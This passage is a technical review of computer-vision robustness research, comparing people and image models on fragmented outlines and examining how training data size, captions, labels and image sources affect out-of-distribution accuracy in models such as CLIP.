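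Fifty people took part, 25 viewing dots and 25 viewing segments. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of the twelve categories, so random guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time. Each person also saw complete outlines and the original colour photographs, and recognized almost all of them.

People saw the images in order from sparse to full, so they might have learned the objects along the way. To check this, Lonnqvist and colleagues showed ten more people the fullest fragmented images without showing them the sparser ones first. This group did about as well as the others, which suggests that learning was not important.

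### Two ways to read out a model's answer

Most of the models had learned to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the experimenters had to convert their output into the twelve categories. The results depend heavily on the method of conversion (the readout).

The zero-shot readout tests whether a model that was never trained on fragments categorizes them correctly. Each ImageNet class counted towards the category it belongs to, much as in the 2021 comparison. This was possible for 621 models.

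The other readout used a decoder, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal features. For every level of fragmentation, Lonnqvist and colleagues made 120 new fragmented images from ImageNet photographs, ten per category. If $z(x)$ is the list of features that the model computes for an image $x$, the decoder chooses

$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c}\,\bigl(w_c\cdot z(x)+b_c\bigr),$$

and only the weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ change during training. The model itself stays the same. This tests whether its features contain the information needed for the task, even if its usual output doesn't make use of it. It could be applied to all 1,038 models. It also gives models some help that people did not get, since the human observers had practised only on other categories and had no labelled fragments to learn from.

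Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted a line to the pretrained models' accuracy against the logarithm of the number of fragments. For people, the line is $0.29\ln x-0.51$, where $x$ is the percentage of fragments shown. The table gives approximate values from the fitted lines.

| | 12% of fragments | 35% | 100% | Gain from doubling the fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% | 20 points |
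| Models with a decoder | 25% | 35% | 44% | 6 points |
| Models, zero-shot | 7% | 11% | 15% | 3 points |

People reached about 50% accuracy with 35% of the fragments, while zero-shot models stayed close to chance throughout. The fitted line puts models with a decoder at four times the chance level with 35% of the fragments, so Lonnqvist and colleagues' description of them as barely above chance seems too harsh. These models were slightly more accurate than people on the sparsest images, but additional fragments helped them much less than they helped people.

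Scores also varied widely among the models. About half of the 1,038 were networks that Lonnqvist and colleagues had trained themselves, some on only a few hundred images, to study the effect of training set size. The failure of most of the models is therefore weak evidence about web-scale pretraining. Models trained on more images tended to score higher, and only those trained on around five billion began to approach human scores. Across all conditions, the best model with a decoder averaged 55%, compared with 59% for the average person and 73% for the best person.

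GPT-4o did far better than any other model without a decoder, and its scores were close to people's. It received the same written instructions as the human observers, including the list of categories, and could refer back to the last few messages. The test images were not public at the time, so it can't have trained on them. As in 2021, people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, so the scores might not be as close if people had longer to look.

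### Dots and line segments

A dot shows only one point on an edge, while a line segment also shows the edge's direction, which helps predict where the next fragment should be. If people join fragments by following their direction, they should recognize objects better from segments than from dots.

People did better with segments, by almost two standard deviations (Cohen's $d$ of 1.96). Models did too, both with a decoder (1.55) and without one (0.84). Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference in accuracy the integration bias. Models with a larger integration bias tended to be more accurate on the fragmented images, and the bias was generally larger in models trained on more data. The researchers conclude that contour integration can be learned from images and does not have to be built into a network. Neuroscientists have traditionally explained it by connections between neighbouring cells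 in an early visual area of the brain, and most of these networks have no equivalent of those connections.

The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive at best. Segments contain more information than dots, so any system that makes some use of their direction should do better with them, even if it doesn't join them into an outline. Integration bias also correlated about as strongly with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs as with accuracy on ImageNet-C (0.67 for both), so it may partly reflect how good a model is in general.

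*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The network generally continued a line through a gap when the segments on either side were aligned, but often produced smudges or misplaced marks when they were offset. Nobody had trained it on a rule about lines, so it must have learned this from its training images, which supports the idea that some contour integration can be learned. But drawing a line across a gap is much simpler than recognizing a sewing machine from scattered fragments.

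### Training on fragments

Lonnqvist and colleagues then trained small CNNs (ResNet-18) on ImageNet photographs and fragmented versions of them, using dots, segments or both. Each training step used a batch of photographs and their fragmented copies, and the objective was the sum of the network's errors on all of them.

Networks trained this way got better at recognizing fragmented objects and slightly worse at recognizing colour photographs. They also developed a higher shape bias than a well-known network trained on stylized images to make it rely on shape. However, the network trained on stylized images had barely half the human integration bias. Training on complete outlines had little effect on either measure, so seeing line drawings doesn't by itself explain the results.

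The specialist networks of 2018 had not generalized even from one kind of noise to another. Training on fragments, by contrast, changed how networks responded to pictures with conflicting shape and texture, which contain no fragments. Recognizing an object from pieces of its outline may force a network to use the object's overall shape, whereas removing noise does not. The training used about 1.2 million photographs and their altered copies, far fewer than web-scale models use. But these small networks remained worse than people at recognizing fragmented objects.

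### Newer models on neighbouring tests

There also seems to be no published rerun of the fragment experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Related tests give a mixed picture.

The most favourable result for models comes from silhouettes, one of the five datasets on which people led in 2021. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models with what appear to be the same ten observers' responses and found that 34 models, including many commercial chat models, were more accurate than people. The test used only 80 silhouettes, so small differences mean little, and the observers had again seen each image only briefly. Even so, people no longer seem to lead on this dataset. A filled silhouette has an unbroken outline, so a model doesn't need to join any pieces, although Athreya and Malladi treat silhouettes as a test of completing incomplete shapes.

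Models did much worse when they had to complete something. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models visual puzzles designed for children. Three kinds of puzzle tested visual closure, the ability to recognize something incomplete: finding shapes hidden among crossing lines, completing objects with missing parts and choosing jigsaw pieces. GPT-4o scored 47 out of 100, GPT-5 scored 71, and three children aged six or seven averaged 95, so GPT-5's gap to the children was about half of GPT-4o's. Three children are too few for a precise human score, but the difference is large enough that this hardly matters.

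GPT-4o's score of 47 here is consistent with its nearly human score on fragmented outlines. A good guess about the whole is enough to name a lamp from scattered segments, but choosing a jigsaw piece requires checking whether its edge fits. Wang and colleagues found that models often relied on similar colours and patterns instead.

The most recent evidence, from November 2026, is *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that three people had all answered correctly. The questions cover tasks such as counting, reading text and following lines. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, solving 65.6% of the questions when it had three attempts at each. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions. These results show that strong models still fail at some things people find easy, but not how common such failures are, because Su and colleagues removed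 questions that models could already answer reliably. This selection problem is even more serious than in the pose experiment. None of the questions specifically tests recognition of fragmented or rotated objects.

### From one shift to another

Changing one thing at a time shows what caused a failure, but the result may not apply to a photograph of an overturned chair in a messy room, where the lighting, background and pose are all unusual at once. Abbas and Deny found that changing an object's size as well as its pose lowered the accuracy of every network further. A model that recognizes objects under each change separately may therefore still fail when the changes occur together. On the other hand, a real photograph has a background, which can help recognition as well as hinder it. A beach, for example, might make a canoe easier to identify.

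Success on one shift also doesn't reliably predict success on another. GPT-4o nearly matched people on fragmented outlines but was 14 points behind them on rotated objects. Masked autoencoders continue a line across a gap, but they did no better than guessing in the 2024 matching test. VGGT did as well as people on that test, although it cannot name objects. None of these results alone shows that a model has, or lacks, a general ability to perceive shape.

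Both recognition experiments also used familiar categories, so a model can make up for poor perception by knowing what canoes and lamps usually look like. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests that such knowledge helps. The models it tested were well below people at recognizing shapes, and they did much worse on abstract shapes than on shapes of objects they could name.

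## What predicts robustness across many finished models

Researchers can run hundreds of publicly available image models on the same test to find which properties go along with high OOD accuracy, without training new models. The amount of training data is the best predictor of accuracy on distorted photographs and fragmented outlines. It is a weaker and less reliable predictor of accuracy on newly collected photographs. These comparisons can't show that more data causes higher accuracy, because models trained on more data also differ in many other ways.

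### The 2021 regression

Geirhos and colleagues ran a regression on the 52 models in their laboratory comparison. They described each model by three either-or properties: transformer or CNN, ImageNet only or more than ImageNet, and trained with labels or self-supervised. They began with one predictor and added others only if the fit improved significantly. The final model for OOD accuracy was

$$\hat a=b_0+b_1L+b_2T+b_3LT,$$

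where $L$ is 1 for a model trained on more than ImageNet and $T$ is 1 for a transformer. The last term is an interaction, which allows extra data to help one architecture more than the other. With only two either-or properties, the model simply predicts the average of each of four groups. The published accuracies give roughly these averages:

| | ImageNet only | More than ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
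| CNNs | 54.0% (37 models) | 69.7% (9 models) |
| Transformers | 64.8% (3 models) | 70.3% (3 models) |

Data size had a very strong effect (p = 4.65 × 10⁻⁹). Architecture had no significant main effect (p = 0.86), but it interacted with data size (p = 0.017). Together, these terms explained about 58% of the variance in accuracy, but predictions were still typically off by 5.9 percentage points.

The table suggests that architecture matters. Among the models labelled as trained on ImageNet alone, transformers led CNNs by almost 11 points, while among the large-data models the two were less than a point apart. In a regression with an interaction, the "main effect" of architecture usually refers to just one level of the other factor, and the reported p-value fits a comparison among the large-data models only.

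The final regression model for accuracy does not include the training objective. The paper's main text reports an interaction between data size and objective, but that result matches the appendix's regression on error consistency. The omission is little evidence about the effect of CLIP's objective, since the regression only distinguished supervised from self-supervised training, and CLIP was the only model of its kind.

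The tiny p-value for data size also overstates the evidence. Its calculation assumes the 52 models are independent, but the twelve large-data models come from only five families, and six of the twelve are versions of BiT-M. The ImageNet-only group also includes old or very small networks, such as AlexNet and SqueezeNet, which lower its average. The seven standard ResNet-type networks with at least 50 layers averaged 57.7%. The advantage of the large-data CNNs shrinks from about 16 points to 12 when they are compared with those seven networks.

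### Scores that data size does not explain

The regression classed both 14 million and 940 million training images as "large", so it can't show whether accuracy keeps rising as the data grows beyond 14 million images. The ResNet-50 models compared earlier suggest that it rises only slowly.

Some individual models are even harder to explain by data size:

| Model | Training images | OOD accuracy |
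|---|---|---|
| SimCLR ResNet-50, normal width | about 1 million | 59.6% |
| SimCLR ResNet-50, double width | about 1 million | 64.4% |
| SimCLR ResNet-50, four times the width | about 1 million | 67.7% |
| SWSL ResNet-50, normal width | 940 million | 67.7% |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |

The widest SimCLR network matched SWSL's ResNet-50 with less than 1/700 of the training images. Width seems to account for much of this, because widening SimCLR raised its score by 8 points on the same images. The control experiment in the 2021 study suggests that SimCLR's way of altering its training images probably helped too.

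Noisy Student's lead over SWSL could come from its architecture, labels or training method. Geirhos and colleagues also tested it on images enlarged to 475 pixels across. The regression includes none of these differences.

### Were the "1M" transformers really trained on one million images?

The interaction between data and architecture depends heavily on three transformers (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L), which the 2021 study lists as trained on ImageNet alone. Geirhos and colleagues took them from timm, a public library of pretrained image models.

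The label for ViT-B is almost certainly wrong. Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)*, the page for a converted copy of timm's weights, describes pretraining on 14 million images in 21,843 classes, followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet. The title of timm's page for the original weights, Hugging Face's *vit_base_patch16_224.orig_in21k_ft_in1k* (2022), encodes the same two steps. Geirhos and colleagues had avoided this easy mistake with two transformers from another library, whose names end in "imagenet1k" although they were also pretrained on 14 million images.

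Judging by its parallel name in timm, ViT-L probably has the same history. ViT-S is less certain, because a May 2022 entry in Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2025) shows that timm's first "small" transformer, from 2020, had a different design from the later one. The library has also replaced its default transformer weights, according to a copy of its release notes hosted by openEuler, a Linux project. A model downloaded today may therefore differ from the one the 2021 study tested, even if it has the same name.

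Moving ViT-B and ViT-L into the large-data group would change the picture considerably:

- ViT-S, at 57.9%, would be the only ImageNet-only transformer left, just 4 points above the average CNN in that group. The interaction would be far from significant.
- ViT-L's 70.6% would no longer show what a transformer can do with ImageNet alone. The best ImageNet-only score would be SimCLR's 67.7%.
- ViT-B would have used as many pretraining images as the model listed as "ViT-B (14M)". The 1.1-point difference between them (65.8% against 66.9%) would have to come from something else, such as fine-tuning.

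Geirhos and colleagues thought that transformers were already better than standard CNNs when trained on one million images, and that training on 14 million images improved them further. Their data would no longer support either claim well. Large-data CNNs would still have an advantage over ImageNet-only CNNs, since that comparison doesn't involve transformers.

### Dataset size and fragmented outlines

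Lonnqvist and colleagues compared far more models, 1,038 from 13 architecture families. The models' accuracy on fragmented outlines, measured with a trained decoder, had a correlation of 0.814 with the number of different images in their training sets, but only 0.334 with the amount of computation they perform per image. Squaring these correlations shows that the number of training images by itself accounts for about 66% of the variance in accuracy, and computation by itself for about 11%.

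In a multiple regression that included both predictors and the architecture family, data was again the most important predictor, and architecture was relatively unimportant. Consistent with this, the best vision transformer averaged 54% across all conditions and the best ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, 55%.

However, the study measured the importance of architecture by averaging the absolute t-values of the architecture families, which is a problem. A t-value is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it depends on the number of models as well as the size of the effect. The estimate for data size draws on all 1,038 models, whereas some families had only 11 to 16, so a small family could have a large effect and still get a modest t-value. Testing all the families together would have been a fairer comparison.

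The correlation of 0.814 also covers training sets ranging from about 500 images to five billion, because it includes the small-data networks that Lonnqvist and colleagues trained themselves. A network trained on 500 images will do badly on nearly any test, so including such networks raises the correlation without showing what happens between one million and one billion images, the range that matters for web-scale pretraining.

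Old architectures are missing from that upper range. The best of the 30 AlexNets scored 33%, but the group trained all of them itself, on at most about 14 million images. The analysis therefore doesn't show how well an AlexNet trained on five billion images would do.

### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

Both regressions predict models' accuracy on unusual images without accounting for their accuracy on ordinary ones. A model might do better on blurry photographs only because it does better on all photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates robustness from general accuracy.

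They give the example of one model that scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. To judge them, one has to know what drop is normal at each level of accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated this from 78 standard models trained on ImageNet. They fitted a straight line after converting both accuracies to log-odds, $\text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

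$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x)=c\,\text{logit}(x)+d.$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy expected from a standard model with ordinary accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats this expectation,

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\bigr).$$

Suppose standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually get 69% on the shifted test, and those with 90% usually get 80%. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy that gets 75% on the shifted test then has an effective robustness of 75 − 69 = +6 points, while one with 90% that gets 76% has 76 − 80 = −4 points.

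Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 models and concentrated on natural shifts. One test was ImageNetV2, new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but every model did worse on the new photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet predicted the standard models' ImageNetV2 scores almost perfectly ($r^2$ = 1.00 after rounding) and their ObjectNet scores nearly as well (0.95). Better architectures, from AlexNet to much newer designs, raised accuracy on both the original and shifted tests but added little extra robustness.

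Models trained on more data were the main exceptions, but not consistently:

| Model | Training data beyond standard ImageNet | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 classes from the full ImageNet collection | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 points |
| Noisy Student | 300 million images from Google's JFT collection | +1.1 points |
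| ResNet-101 | The same JFT collection | −0.23 points |

The last two models drew on the same collection, but only one gained anything. The largest gain came from training on part of the full ImageNet collection, which has about 14 million images, far fewer than the Instagram set. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter. But the differences in gains are small, and the models also vary in other ways.

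On other shifts the gains were much larger. The best model trained on extra data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The gain from extra data can therefore be two points or almost thirty, depending on the test. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to common synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). Good results on the seventeen laboratory datasets are thus weak evidence of robustness to ordinary photographs taken in new places.

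Effective robustness compares a model with standard models of the same accuracy, not with people. Noisy Student lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 when a standard model of its accuracy would have lost 8.6, so most of the drop remained. A model can also have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate on the shifted images. On a test of similar video frames, networks trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than comparable networks without this training. They trailed by even more on the ordinary frames.

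The baseline also doesn't always follow one line. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Choosing images by one network's mistakes, as in the pose experiment, can therefore produce a test on which later networks improve quickly.

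### Why these comparisons cannot isolate a cause

Companies that collect a billion images usually also train a larger network, for longer and with newer methods. Suppose that accuracy $a$ depends on both the logarithm of the number of images, $D$, and the logarithm of model size, $M$:

$$a=\beta_0+\beta_D D+\beta_M M+\varepsilon,\qquad M=\gamma_0+\gamma D+u.$$

The second equation describes how model size tends to increase with dataset size. A regression on $D$ alone then estimates a slope of $\beta_D+\gamma\beta_M$, which attributes part of the effect of model size to data. If ten times the data alone added 1 point, ten times the model size alone added 4, and model size rose half as fast as data on the log scale, the regression would estimate that ten times the data adds 3 points.

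Model size and dataset size often vary together, so adding model size to the regression may not separate their effects. Lonnqvist and colleagues report that computation per image and dataset size were strongly correlated across their models, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to robustness. They describe these findings as observational.

Other differences are harder to put into a regression:

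- **Augmentation.** Many training methods crop, recolour or blur the images as the network learns. Such changes can resemble the distortions in a test.
- **Label source.** BiT-M learned from annotators' labels, Noisy Student partly from another network's guesses, and CLIP from captions.
- **Variety.** A count of images can't distinguish a million near-identical product photos from a million different scenes.

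Fifty-two models don't provide enough independent cases to estimate all these effects. Even a thousand models don't help much if they mostly repeat the same combinations.

In one experiment, Taori and colleagues varied the data directly, training networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet and, in other runs, on fewer classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. This suggests that adding more images of the same kind raises accuracy without raising effective robustness. But the experiment used at most ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and they note that an effect might appear only with much larger datasets. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained their own models on up to about 14 million images. Above that size, both analyses rely on models that other groups trained for their own purposes, and those models differ in many ways besides the amount of data.

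## Retraining experiments that vary objective, labels and data source

Training new models that differ in only one respect gives better evidence of cause than comparing finished models. In these experiments, robustness to natural shifts such as sketches and new photographs depends mostly on the choice of training images, and captions add little. There is less evidence on blur, noise and other distortions, but augmentation and architecture seem to matter more there. Most of the experiments measure accuracy on variants of ImageNet and don't test people, so they help explain why models improved but can't show whether models have caught up with people.

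### Controls in the 2021 comparison

Geirhos and colleagues ran several such controls alongside their laboratory comparison. One concerned SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to match two copies of the same photograph, altered by cropping, flipping, colour changes and blur. SimCLR networks did much better than the other self-supervised networks on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass images, although none of the alterations adds noise. To find out whether the objective was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues compared two SimCLR networks of different widths with networks trained with ordinary labels on images altered in the same way. The label-trained networks did just as well, so the advantage came from the altered images, not the self-supervised objective.

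Another control tested whether CLIP does well because it learned from better labels than ImageNet's, about 6% of which are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images, then trained two ResNet-50s from scratch, one on CLIP's top answer for each image and the other on its full list of probabilities. Neither was more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50, so CLIP's answers alone did not pass on its robustness. The experiment is a weaker test of whether cleaner labels help, because CLIP's labels were probably not cleaner than the originals. The two networks agreed with ImageNet's original labels on only 64% and 65% of test images, compared with about 77% for a standard ResNet-50.

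Geirhos and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP that uses a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer. It did poorly on nearly everything except high-pass images, despite having the same objective and the same 400 million captioned images as the transformer version. So neither CLIP's data nor its objective is enough to produce high accuracy on distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that objective and architecture interact. That is plausible, because a ResNet-50 can benefit from web-scale data: SWSL's scored 67.7% after training on 940 million images with hashtags. But nobody outside OpenAI can train a ResNet-50 with ordinary labels on CLIP's private dataset, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

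Radford and colleagues had found that architecture made no difference to CLIP's robustness. That finding is compatible with the result from Geirhos's group because Radford's group measured effective robustness (OOD accuracy beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts) on natural shifts, while Geirhos's group measured plain accuracy, mostly on synthetic distortions.

The cleanest control compared five ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with increasing amounts of adversarial training. Their OOD accuracies, from no adversarial training to the strongest, were 54.5%, 55.1%, 54.7%, 53.0% and 50.1%. Mild adversarial training made almost no difference, and strong adversarial training made the networks worse at recognizing randomly distorted images, even though shape bias rose with each increase. Changing the objective can therefore make a network rely more on shape, as people do, and still lower its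 accuracy on OOD images.

### Captions against labels on the same images

Fang and colleagues list five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. They rule out one, the number of training images, based on earlier experiments with random subsets of a dataset, such as Taori and colleagues'. They test the other four themselves: the kind of images, captions during training, text prompts at test time, and CLIP's matching (contrastive) objective.

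To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where their owners had given them titles, descriptions and tags. The researchers started with the 14.2 million web addresses in a 2011 release of the full ImageNet collection and kept the Flickr images in the 1,000 standard classes. They then removed captions containing profanity and images that were not in the standard training set, which left 463,622 images in a dataset they call ImageNet-Captions. One picture of a payphone, for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". For 94% of the images, the class name appears somewhere in the text.

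They trained one ResNet-50 on these images and their captions using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The label-trained network was far more accurate, so they also trained label-based versions on smaller random subsets of the images to get classifiers about as accurate as the caption-trained network. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
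|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| **Captions, all images** | **31.5** | **24.0** | **10.9** | **2.7** | **9.1** |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

A label-trained network with the caption model's ImageNet accuracy should score about halfway between the scores in the 30% and 40% rows. The caption model falls slightly below that on three of the shifted tests and about two points above it on ObjectNet, so captions gave no general gain in robustness. The two kinds of training differed in optimizer and length (32 passes through the data with captions, 90 with labels), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions as well as Fang and colleagues suggest. But the conclusion would change only if those differences cancelled out a large benefit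 from captions.

Half a million captions may be too few to teach a model much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text half of OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, and trained only the image half from scratch. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve. Replacing the captions with phrases such as "a photo of a" plus the class name raised accuracy to 50.5%, again without improving effective robustness. The extra detail in real captions seems to have made the classes harder to learn.

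All of these models are weak. The caption model recognizes fewer than one in ten ObjectNet images, so Fang and colleagues' argument holds only if patterns among weak models continue among strong ones.

### Matching CLIP without a language model

The ImageNet-Captions models were nowhere near as robust as OpenAI's CLIP, whether they had learned from captions or labels. If captions were not the missing ingredient, a model trained on more varied images should become more robust without them. Fang and colleagues tested this on YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr images with captions on which CLIP-style training was known to produce some robustness. They trained a vision transformer in two steps:

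1. Pretrain it with SimCLR on the images alone.
2. Search the captions for ImageNet class names, keep the images that match exactly one class, and fine-tune the model on them with ordinary labels.

The search found labels for 1.69 million images, 11.4% of the total. The labels were crude and the classes varied widely in size, from one image in the rarest to 280,351 in the most common.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
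|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The model without a language component came within about two points of CLIP on ImageNet and one point on the shifted tests, and its effective robustness was similar. Its labels came from searching captions for class names, so this level of robustness doesn't require learning from whole sentences. Fang and colleagues think captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on a wide variety of images without paying annotators to label them consistently.

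Fang and colleagues tested over a hundred prompt variations on a trained CLIP model. They used between 1 and 80 templates, dropped the templates, or surrounded the class name with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on ordinary and shifted images. Prompt wording can therefore greatly change a model's OOD accuracy, as Jaini and colleagues found, without being the source of its robustness.

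Contrastive objectives didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Several image-only contrastive methods, including a later version of SimCLR, produced little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. Masked autoencoders, which are not contrastive, did somewhat better but remained far less robust than CLIP. Fang and colleagues couldn't explain why they did better.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Models trained on YFCC were more robust than models trained on ImageNet, with or without captions, so the source of the images matters. The evidence that diversity is the reason is weaker, because they didn't vary diversity while holding everything else about the images fixed. YFCC also differs from ImageNet in what people photographed and how.

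### Six sources of web images

If diversity were what mattered, combining two web datasets should produce a more robust model than either one alone. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, found that it did not. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 on images from six sources:

| Source | Where the images come from | Images |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million |
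| LAION | Web pages | 15 million |
| Conceptual Captions | Web pages | 12 million |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | 12 million |
| Shutterstock | A stock photo site | 15 million |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million |

The best training source depended on the type of distribution shift. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, while RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet's household objects. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the rest on ImageNet-R's paintings and other renditions. Wikipedia's images, though carefully curated, did not consistently beat sources with little filtering. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced the same relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy, so that test can't be used to rank their robustness.

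Nguyen and colleagues then mixed YFCC and LAION. A model trained on 7.5 million images from each had effective robustness between that of a model trained only on YFCC and one trained only on LAION, as did a model trained on all 30 million images. When they changed the proportions in steps, effective robustness shifted smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Although the mixture was more varied than either source, training on it produced a less robust model than training on the better source alone.

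Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, had the same effect as training a single model on both sources. Dataset builders can therefore predict the effect of adding a new source by training a small model on it and averaging its outputs with those of an existing model. This can save considerable computation, since the largest CNN version of OpenAI's CLIP took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors.

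### Why a mixture ends up in between

Nguyen and colleagues explain the dilution with a simplified model of learning. Suppose there are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each image is a list of $d$ numbers, $x=y\theta+\text{noise}$. The vector $\theta$ is the direction that separates the classes. It is different for the training images ($\theta$), the ordinary test ($\theta_1$) and the shifted test ($\theta_2$). A model trained on $n$ images learns a noisy estimate of $\theta$ and classifies a new image by which side it falls on. When $n$ and $d$ are both large, its accuracy on test $j$ is

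$$\text{Acc}_j=\Phi\!\left(\cos(\theta_j,\theta)\,\frac{\rho_j\,\rho\,\alpha}{\xi}\right),\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{n/d}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\rho_j$ and $\rho$ describe how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in the test and training images, and $\xi$ is the randomness of the training method. The cosine is 1 if the training and test directions coincide. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to both accuracies and dividing gives

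$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_1)}=\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}.$$

The number of images and the training method determine the model's accuracy but cancel out of the ratio, which depends only on the tests and the direction of the training data. Combining two datasets produces a weighted average of their directions, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the resulting ratio lies between the two original ones.

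For example, if the ratio is 0.5, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy, for which $\Phi^{-1}$ is 1, has a shifted accuracy of $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%. Training on four times as many images doubles $\alpha$, which raises ordinary accuracy to 98% and shifted accuracy to 84% without changing effective robustness. A better source with a ratio of 0.8 would have raised shifted accuracy to 79% without any extra images. The title *Quality Not Quantity* therefore applies to effective robustness, but more data can still greatly improve raw OOD accuracy, which is what comparisons with people measure.

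The same simplified model may explain why filtering works. LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to score how similar each image was to its caption, and discarded every image that scored below 0.3. In the simplified model, filtering with a more robust model always moves the training data in a helpful direction. Nguyen and colleagues note that this doesn't fully justify LAION's procedure, because nobody had measured how robust a model trained on the unfiltered web pages would be. If this explanation is right, some of the robustness of models trained on LAION comes from the earlier CLIP model.

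Most of these experiments used 15 million images or fewer. Nguyen and colleagues expect the results to hold for larger datasets because, in earlier work, models trained on small and large amounts of similar data followed the same trend. This is a reasonable extrapolation for natural shifts, but they did not test noise, blur or any other synthetic distortion.

### Captions and labels in later experiments

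*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* provides further evidence that captions are unnecessary for robustness. It uses a training set for 100 ImageNet classes in which every image has both a caption and a label. Training on captions and training on labels gave similar accuracy when there were few images, but the label-trained networks became more robust as images were added. A ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labeled images had roughly the same average accuracy on four shifted tests as OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images.

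That comparison favors the smaller model, whose creators selected its training images for the 100 classes in the test and used SimCLR's alterations during training, while CLIP used only cropping and resizing. The result shows that a narrow task doesn't require web-scale data, but not that 2.4 million images can replace 400 million for recognizing anything a user might name. The same paper cites a contrary result by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, who found that training with captions worked better than SimCLR when the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent.

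In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the training images and whether training used captions. They trained ResNet-50s either mostly on photographs or on photographs plus several other styles, always leaving out the test style. They kept the total dataset size about the same. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Style tested | Photographs, CLIP | Photographs, labels | Several styles, CLIP | Several styles, labels |
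|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 19.5 | 15.0 | 30.1 | 27.4 |
| Clip art | 20.3 | 17.6 | 27.4 | 30.8 |
| Paintings | 34.1 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 35.7 |
| Infographics | 11.8 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| Quick doodles | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 10.1 |

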